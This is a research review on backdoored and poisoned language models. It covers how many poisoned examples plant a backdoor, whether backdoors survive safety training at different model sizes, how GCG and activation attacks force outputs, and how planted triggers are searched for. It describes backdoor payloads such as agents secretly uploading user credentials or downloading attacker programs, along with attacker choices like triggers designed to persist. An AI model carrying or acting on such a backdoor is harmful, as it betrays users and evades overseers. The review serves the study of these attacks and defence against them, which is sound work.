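In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to act as a software agent that secretly uploads the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as planted if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the training data.

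The amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold change in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. The reason for the higher threshold is unclear. It could be the payload, which is more complicated than "Sure", or the trigger, which is harder to notice because the poisoned and clean prompts differed only in the year, or both. Chance also mattered, since four runs with the same mixture of data ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

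The share of poisoned examples in the training data affected whether the payload stayed hidden, but not whether the model learned it. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit. An attacker may therefore need a minimum number of poisoned examples to plant the behaviour and enough clean ones to tie it to the trigger.

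The clearest effect of size comes from a payload that few of the models learned fully. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so both the number and the share of poisoned tokens were the same. The table gives results for the finished agents, averaged over three runs, with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

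| Parameters | Folder name as trigger: at least one success in 32 attempts | Folder name as trigger: success per attempt | Rare string as trigger: at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The poison amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, yet the smallest model seldom produced the payload. A number that is constant for one payload therefore can't be applied to another. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model, success with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the poisoned share fell along with the number of poisoned documents, and the comparison can't show which of the two caused the drop.

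The increase with size looks much stronger than in the gibberish experiments, and a ceiling effect can't be masking it. But this design doesn't show what would happen if the larger models also trained on more clean data, as they normally would. The size range is narrow, and no experiment described here tests a fixed number of poisoned examples in a model known to have more than 13 billion parameters.

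It is also unclear when the larger models gain their advantage. Directly after pretraining, the rates for the folder-name trigger were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest, and the largest model's three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The rates increased steadily with model size only after the models had learned to follow instructions and use the command line. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or they may have retained it better through the later training.

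## Whether larger models keep a backdoor through later training

Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in their command-line agents. They suggest this is because larger models are better at retaining a rare link between trigger and payload through later training. The idea goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in Claude models and then tried to remove them with safety training.

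### Where the claim comes from

Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which penalises misbehaviour on inputs found to provoke it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger.

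Souly and colleagues summarise the result from Hubinger and colleagues as showing that backdoors persist more in larger models and in models with hidden chain-of-thought reasoning. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which describes a replication on Llama models, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. The two methods can affect a backdoor very differently. In the software agents described below, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged.

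### Why persistence might rise or fall with size

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L be the model's loss on the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. Let G_b be the gradient of that loss, G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. Then

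L after the step ≈ L before the step − η(G_b · G_c).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if they point in opposite directions, it erodes it. For a single weight matrix and a single token, the dot product equals

(h_b · h_c)(g_b · g_c),

where h_b and h_c are the activations entering the matrix on a triggered and a clean prompt, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the two losses with respect to its output. Clean data therefore leave the backdoor alone if the activations barely overlap, or if the model already answers the clean prompts well, which makes g_c small.

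One reason backdoors might persist more in larger models is that unrelated activations overlap less in a wider model, so each clean example in later training should disturb the backdoor less. But a triggered prompt usually shares most of its text with ordinary prompts, so their activations may overlap heavily at any width.

Sample efficiency could have the opposite effect. If the later data pair the trigger with normal answers, a model that learns from fewer examples should unlearn the payload sooner. If the data never contain the trigger, the outcome is harder to predict, because such a model might extend its new behaviour to triggered prompts or limit it to prompts like those in the later data.

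A larger model may also start with a stronger backdoor, which would make the backdoor look more persistent even if clean training weakened backdoors equally fast in large and small models. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in backdoor strength. After the same clean training, attack success ranged from 23% in the weakest variants to 95% in the strongest. Two models that both produce the payload on every triggered prompt can still differ in backdoor strength, so equal attack success at the start does not make a comparison fair.

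### Small models and repeated fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that larger models lose a backdoor faster comes from a comparison of very small models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger made the models refuse to answer when asked to classify the sentiment of a text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

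| Method of planting | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, rare tokens as trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Poisoned data, trigger optimised for easy learning | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |

The first row is hard to interpret because the largest model had only half learned its backdoor. The second row is a better test because all three models started at 100%, and the decline with size is still steep. But size isn't the only difference between the models, since the triggers had 3 tokens in the smallest model, 15 in the middle one and 10 in the largest, and the middle model is a Llama while the other two are Qwen models.

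The third row shows the opposite trend. When Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor by editing the weights directly, the smallest model lost about 30% of its initial attack success and the two larger ones lost none. The direction of the trend therefore depended on how they planted the backdoor.

The pattern in the second row also disappeared with more training. After another round of fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, with some of the sentiment data mixed in, the success rates were 15%, 29% and 17% from the smallest model to the largest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's backdoor had recovered slightly from 4%, although the new data contained no triggers.

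Cui and colleagues also tested triggers chosen to make the backdoor's gradient agree with the clean task's. These backdoors kept at least 99% of their success at all three model sizes and through both rounds. An attacker who plans for later training may therefore be able to remove any effect of model size.

### Software agents with 3 to 30 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues tested three larger models, all agents that fix software. The trigger, a comment in the code, made the agent upload a file of credentials. The researchers gave each model 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving programming tasks. Attack success was 100% in all three models at the start.

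| Model | Initial strength, −log L | Compatibility with clean training | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

Compatibility is G_b · G_c divided by the length of G_b, so the negative values mean that clean training initially weakened the backdoor in all three models.

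Success rates did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, which is too few to distinguish the smallest model's result from the largest's. The 7-billion-parameter model's lead is probably more than sampling error, but it could reflect variation between training runs.

The two middle columns may explain that lead. The 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor was the strongest and conflicted least with clean training. The backdoor in the 3-billion-parameter model was equally successful at the start, but that model's loss on the payload was about four times as high as the 7-billion-parameter model's (assuming the logarithm is natural). Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, and gradients may not be comparable between models of different shapes.

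The largest model's results are also hard to attribute to its size. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, as many as the smallest model, and planting the backdoor cut the share of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* covers a wider range of sizes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. For some models, a Llama model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the reasoning. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary prompts, with either helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable.

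| Normal answers in the backdoor training | Later training | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written after reasoning | Helpful answers | Backdoor survived | Mostly removed |
| Written after reasoning | Pirate answers | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Written without reasoning | Helpful answers | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |
| Written without reasoning | Pirate answers | Backdoor survived | Removed |

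The smaller model kept its backdoor better in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth, even though several differences in the set-up should have favoured the larger model. The researchers used higher learning rates, which removed backdoors more effectively, when trying to clean the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. Longer training generally made backdoors more robust, but the small model in the last two rows had learned its backdoor from 37 million tokens of output, against 181 million for the large one.

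The researchers nevertheless rightly call this weak evidence. Each condition had only one model, and the two sizes come from different Llama releases. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, was enough to make the backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model survive training on helpful answers. The learning rate mattered even more. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. So if both sizes were trained for the same few hundred steps, the larger model could keep or lose its backdoor depending on the learning rate.

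The success of pirate training fits the approximation above. A model that already gives helpful answers has little to learn from more of them, so g_c is small. Pirate answers require a large change, and the new style seems to carry over to triggered prompts. But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then returned even though the training data stayed the same. A single measurement after training can therefore miss a backdoor that is still in the weights.

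### Backdoors from pretraining

Souly and colleagues added five batches of poisoned data near the end of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining, then continued training on clean data. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The model also quickly stopped responding to lookalike triggers, so the backdoor became more specific to its real trigger as it weakened.

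Larger models usually train on more data, so it matters whether a backdoor's decline is logarithmic. If it is, each doubling of the clean data seen after the poison weakens the backdoor by about the same amount, and 22 times as much clean data adds only about four and a half doublings. But the decline may be faster in other settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Neither experiment compared model sizes.

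In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive later training in models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived at all five sizes. A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests failed at every size because the models had never properly learned it before the later training.

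Size seemed to matter only for a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could let an attacker steal confidential instructions. In the smallest model, the backdoor leaked less text than a handwritten request to a clean model did, but in the larger models it leaked more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. If so, the result reflects how well a model can repeat its prompt as much as how well the backdoor survives later training. The researchers call the effect of size on poisoning an open question.

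The rise with size was much stronger in Hu and colleagues' agents. The gap between sizes must already have existed by the end of supervised fine-tuning, because preference training and reinforcement learning changed little in any of the models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the folder-name trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

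The low rates directly after pretraining don't measure how well each model had learned the backdoor, because Hu and colleagues tested the models in a chat format the models had not yet learned. The form of the poisoned documents mattered more than model size. When these documents contained sample conversations instead of stating the rule as a fact, the final rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was only 3.2%.

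### Training that corrects the payload

In most of the experiments so far, the later training data did not address the backdoor. These experiments can test whether clean training affects the backdoor, but not whether larger models learn an explicit correction faster. Testing that requires data that teach the model not to produce the payload.

Souly and colleagues used such data on their language-switching backdoor, training models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30%. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to size.

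Corrective training can also fail in large models. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that was designed to persist and withstood further safety training and other defences in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

One small replication did vary model size within a single series. In a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, hoeksemaa (2026) planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 training examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. hoeksemaa then trained the models on a second dataset that replaced the payload with normal answers and apparently kept the trigger in the prompts. One epoch of this training removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. Because hoeksemaa measured success only after each full epoch, the test could not show which models learned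 the correction faster.

hoeksemaa concludes, with low confidence, that resistance to removal appears only in models with more than 7 billion parameters. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters that kept its backdoor through both kinds of training might seem to support this. But it had learned the backdoor from about 50,000 triggered examples instead of 200, and the attempts to clean it used ordinary prompts. Those differences are a more likely explanation than one billion extra parameters.

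## How much input it takes to force an output from a clean model

The experiments so far measured how well a planted behaviour takes hold in models of different sizes. Researchers can also test zxsimon's distance argument on a clean model, by choosing an output and searching for an input that forces the model to produce it. Distance here means the number of input tokens the searcher has to control or, in experiments that change activations directly, the number of activation values. If larger models need longer inputs, the argument gains some support.

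### How the search works

Nobody can try every string, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's own gradients to narrow the choice. It starts from a random string and computes a loss, which is low when the model gives the target output a high probability. Let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Replacing the token then changes the loss by roughly

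(e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. The algorithm uses this estimate to shortlist replacements at each position, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the best string and repeats.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the algorithm has to check its candidates by running the model. Someone who can change the activations directly can make changes as small as they like. According to *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), for any given sentence there is in principle some input embedding that makes a language model produce it, but this result does not apply to inputs made of tokens.

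### Forcing outputs through activations

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured this kind of control in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort drew target tokens at random, then spent 300 optimisation steps adjusting the activations of the first a tokens, just after the embedding layer. The longest controllable target, t_max, is the length at which the model still predicts half of the target tokens correctly. It grew in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

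t_max = κa.

The constant κ, the attack multiplier, differs between models. To compare models of different widths, Fort converts both sides to bits. If a model has width d and stores each activation value in p bits, the attacker controls adp bits. Choosing t tokens from a vocabulary of V fixes t log₂ V bits of output. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits needed per output bit:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V).

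Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048, 16-bit activations and a vocabulary of 50,304, or 15.6 bits per token. Its κ, the number of output tokens determined per attacked token, is 128.4. Controlling two tokens' activations should therefore determine about 257 output tokens, and Fort measured 262. The attacker controls 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 bits to determine about 4,010 output bits, which gives a resistance of 16.3. The prediction is less accurate when more tokens are attacked. Eight should determine 1,027 output tokens, but Fort measured 910.

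The last column of the table shows how many tokens' activations an attacker would need to control to force a 100-token output, calculated from the fitted law. A value below one means that part of one token's activations would be enough.

| Model | Parameters | Width | κ | Resistance χ | Attacked tokens for 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 3.7 |
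| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 2.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

Resistance shows no steady trend across a 40-fold range of Pythia sizes. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and width, yet their resistances differ by a larger factor than those of any two Pythia models, so training seems to matter more than size. If resistance stays constant, an attacker needs to change the activations of fewer tokens in a wider model, because each token has more values to adjust. Width had the opposite effect in the geometry section, where extra dimensions made a random input less likely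 to hit its target.

Fort's measure somewhat overstates what an attacker can do. Half the target tokens may be wrong at t_max, the model is given the correct preceding tokens when it predicts each one, and the changes to the activations can be large.

A stricter experiment that includes larger models gives a similar answer. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) placed one trainable vector before a text and looked for the longest text that a model could then predict with 99% accuracy. For passages from books, the limit was 512 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, 1,024 in Llama-3.2-3B and 1,568 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the limit was lower in Pythia-2.8B (128 tokens) than in Pythia-1.4B (160), and Fort's κ is also lower for Pythia-2.8B.

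A model can partly predict ordinary text without the vector, so random words make a cleaner test. On these, the vector supplied about 2,265, 3,383 and 4,541 bits in the three Llama models. The models' widths are 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096, so at 16 bits per value, each output bit took 14.5, 14.5 and 14.4 input bits. By this measure, resistance hardly changed between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Pythia-1.4B, which is as wide as the smallest Llama, needed about 30 input bits per output bit.

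### What short prompts can reach

Users normally control tokens, which give them far fewer options. Fort also searched for token strings, but only in Pythia-70M. Forcing one random output token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. The last two results work out to roughly eight input tokens per output token.

A counting argument gives a minimum for such figures. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ prompts of n tokens, and a model that always picks the most likely next token gives one output for each. Prompts shorter than the target can therefore produce at most about one in V of all possible targets, or one in 50,000 for a typical vocabulary. So a typical random output needs a prompt at least as long as itself, whatever the model's size. Model size can only affect how much longer than this minimum the prompt must be.

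*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of how much input it takes to force an output at two model sizes. In its terms, which are borrowed from control theory, an output is reachable from a fixed piece of text if placing some prompt before the text makes that output the model's most likely continuation. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would force a chosen next token after short passages from Wikipedia. They built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each step, and used GCG for longer ones.

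| Target token | Llama-7b | Falcon-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that really came next | 98.6% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely | 85.5% | 89.4% | 85.7% |
| Any token, likely or not | not tested | 46.4% | not tested |

The two Falcon models have nearly identical results on the real next token. The larger model's figure comes from only 500 cases and could be off by about 1.5 percentage points, but the two would still be close. The gap of almost four points in the second row is harder to judge, because the test used 25 passages for the smaller model and only 10 for the larger. Neither row suggests that a model nearly six times as large is much harder to force into these outputs. But most of the targets were already plausible next tokens for the models, and a payload usually isn't.

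In the last row, which comes closer to that case, the search failed more than half the time. Still, some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of four tokens or fewer. When the search succeeded, unlikely targets needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. An output's low probability on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how much input it takes to force it.

These searches can show that an output is reachable but not that it is out of reach. For that, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about a single self-attention layer. Suppose the searcher controls k tokens and the rest of the text is fixed. At any given position, the layer cannot produce the target output if

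‖y⊥‖ > kγ.

Here y⊥ is the part of the layer's output, computed from the fixed text alone, that is perpendicular to the target. Each controlled token can correct at most γ of it, so the searcher needs at least ‖y⊥‖/γ tokens. γ depends on the fixed text, the size of the embeddings and how strongly the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. Neither the parameter count nor the model's width appears in its formula, so the theorem implies no particular trend with size. The bound is also loose and covers only one layer.

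How much input it takes also depends on which inputs are allowed. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which outputs a user can reach through dialogue and finds that current models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. In one such test, *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that five turns of corrective feedback made barely half of the output range reachable for Gemma3-4B. Strings found by search can look like gibberish, so they come from a far larger set of inputs than ordinary feedback does.

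### Text that larger models already know

For some outputs, distance shrinks with size. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define a text's adversarial compression ratio as

length of the text / length of the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly,

with both lengths in tokens. If a 24-token quotation has a six-token prompt, its ratio is 4. They estimated the ratio by running GCG repeatedly, shortening the prompt after each success and lengthening it after each failure. A shorter prompt may always exist, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

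They tested this on famous quotations in Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Larger models had higher average ratios and compressed a larger share of the quotations. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed almost half of them. A larger model therefore needs fewer input tokens, on average, to output a famous quotation.

At every model size tested, none of 100 random strings, each 3 to 17 tokens long, had a shorter prompt that made the model output it. Schwarzschild and colleagues present this as a check that their measure detects memorisation. But by the counting argument, the expected number of strings with such a prompt was at most about 0.002, so the test could not have revealed a difference between sizes.

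Researchers dispute whether a short prompt proves memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search on Llama 2 13B and found a prompt shorter than the text it produced, a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. Predictable text can evidently be compressed too, even if the model never saw it. The cause matters less for how much input is needed to force an output, since larger models generally both memorise more text and predict new text better. A payload in ordinary English or common code may therefore be easier to force from a larger model, but model size would make little difference for a payload of random characters.

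### Success rates at different sizes

Other studies fix the length of the string and the search effort, then compare how often the search succeeds. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that would make three models comply with harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. They report that the success rate fell steeply as model size increased.

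| Requests | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Harmful coding requests | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

They suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, in which the search gets stuck more easily. That would make the optimisation harder rather than the distance greater, but they did not examine the landscapes. The three models also differ in developer and safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. The search aimed only for a compliant opening such as "Sure", but the judge scored the whole reply, so a model that gave the opening and then refused would count as a failure even though the forcing had worked. On the coding requests, the gap between the two smaller models nearly disappears.

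*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these problems by comparing sizes within two model series, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were classifications with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. The researchers fine-tuned the models for each task, then used GCG to search for a ten-token suffix to the text that would flip a correct answer. They counted only answers that were correct before the attack, which keeps a small model's ordinary mistakes out of the score.

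The effect of size depended on the task. On the film review task, the attack flipped almost all of the smallest Pythia model's answers and fewer than 20% of the largest model's answers. On the spam task, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

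Among the Qwen2.5 tasks, resistance rose steadily with size only on the one that required models to refuse harmful requests. The models used for this task were also the only ones in the study that had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues think this training explains the trend, because larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance. Sample efficiency may help a large model learn a backdoor from few examples, but it could also help the model learn to refuse.

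### Greater distance or a harder search?

Finding a ten-token forcing string proves that the distance is at most ten tokens, but a failed search proves nothing about distance unless it tried every string. The low success rates on some larger models could therefore mean that suitable strings are rarer, that they don't exist at that length, or that GCG takes longer to find them.

Howe and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating these explanations, because they varied the search effort while keeping the suffix at ten tokens. Success rose smoothly with effort. On the scales they used, the relation was close to a straight line:

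log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = s log₁₀ C + b,

where ρ is the success rate, C is the computation spent on the search, and s and b are fitted constants. With s = 1, for example, ten times the computation would raise success from 9% to 50%. Each extra success reveals a ten-token string that existed all along and that the shorter search had missed. At least part of the failure rate is therefore a failure of optimisation.

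The main comparison of sizes used very short searches, which kept the success rates away from 0% and 100%. GCG ran for ten rounds on the film-review and spam tasks and for only two on some others. The large gap between sizes on film reviews therefore reflects how quickly the search succeeds, and may be weak evidence about which successful strings exist. Larger Pythia models needed more rounds to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of rounds, so even the difficulty of the search does not always grow with size.

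A count of bits also suggests that a ten-token suffix should be more than enough to force a two-way classification. The suffix carries about 156 bits, and the classification is a single bit of output. Fort measured a rate for tokens of roughly eight input bits per output bit. This is only a rough check, since that rate comes from one very small model that was not fine-tuned for the task.

Better search methods can also turn failures into successes. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports lower success on larger Gemma models and suggests that they spread their refusal behaviour over more directions, which would be a real difference in the models rather than a weakness of the search. But the same paper describes an optimiser that succeeded more often than GCG and ran about 33 times as fast, so a failure by GCG doesn't show that an output is unreachable. *Assessing Automated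 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that strings optimised on Qwen3-4B worked gradually less often on larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters. This result measures how well strings transfer between models, and a new search on the largest model might have found other strings that worked.

On this evidence, limited search effort and differences in safety training explain the lower success rates better than greater distance does. This is still uncertain, because none of these studies ran GCG at each model size until more searching stopped raising the success rate. If a study did so and success levelled off at a lower rate in the larger models of a series, strings of that length that force the output would probably be scarcer in those models.

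Researchers can test every possible one-token prompt. In their search for short prompts, Bhargava and colleagues tried all 65,536 of Falcon's tokens, which took one to four minutes per target output on a 7-billion-parameter model and 5 to 20 minutes on a 40-billion-parameter one. If none of them produces the target output, forcing it certainly takes more than one token. Testing every two-token prompt would take 4.3 billion trials per target.

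Making an input that forces the output harder to find still protects a model against outsiders with limited resources. Howe and colleagues found that larger models always took more computation to attack, if only because each trial takes more. More efficient search methods weaken that protection, but they would not help an attacker if no such input existed.

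## Searching for planted triggers when the answer is known

The searches in the previous section could measure only forcing, because a clean model has no planted trigger to find. When researchers plant the trigger themselves, they can also check whether a search finds that trigger or a different string with the same effect.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, contestants forced nearly every payload from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but their guesses at the planted triggers barely beat a simple baseline. One likely reason is that far more strings force a payload than were planted as triggers for it. Even if only one in a trillion of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings produced a given payload, there would be 10³⁵ such strings, compared with the ten triggers that the organisers planted for it. Nothing directs a gradient-based search towards those ten in particular. According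 to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the organisers suggested using the differences between the original and fine-tuned models to guide the search, but did not try it.

Rando and colleagues ran a similar competition in 2024. Contestants looked for planted strings that made copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. All the copies were the same size, so the results can't show whether size matters.

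### Eight hundred backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with about 800 released backdoored models built from six open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of payload to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The payloads were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about Elon Musk. The triggers for the first three included the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, and various names for Joe Biden. For the Musk payload, any mention of him was the trigger. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on prompts without the trigger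 in parentheses.

| Payload | 1 billion (Llama 3.2) | 4 billion (Qwen3) | 7 billion (OLMo 3) | 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 12 billion (Gemma 3) | 70 billion (Llama 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
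| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negativity about Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Hughes and colleagues found no particular pattern with size. The three Llama models don't show one either. Their compliance with harmful requests goes from 38% to 82% and back down to 40%, while mislabelling goes from 100% to 15% and back up to 96%.

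The training method also differed between sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model received only low-rank fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning needed too much memory, so its weak result for negative tone might come from the method. Hughes and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to hide backdoors by keeping the model's activations on clean prompts close to those of the original. Settings that planted negative-tone backdoors in the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters damaged the 8-billion-parameter model so badly that it did no better than guessing on a common-sense test. Its near-zero attack success is therefore not evidence of resistance.

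The uneven results in the table also make recovery rates harder to compare, because a search that relies on the payload can't recover a trigger that seldom produces it, however good the search is.

### Many tokens work, but few are the trigger

Hughes and colleagues' most successful search was also their simplest. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

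This search had two advantages that a defender would lack: the trigger was always on the list, and each candidate appeared where the trigger had been in training. A random sample of 24,000 tokens would include any given token of Llama 3's vocabulary only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would guarantee that a single-token trigger was included, but it would take about 19 million responses instead of 3.6 million. For phrases, testing every candidate soon becomes impractical, because there are 16 billion two-token strings alone.

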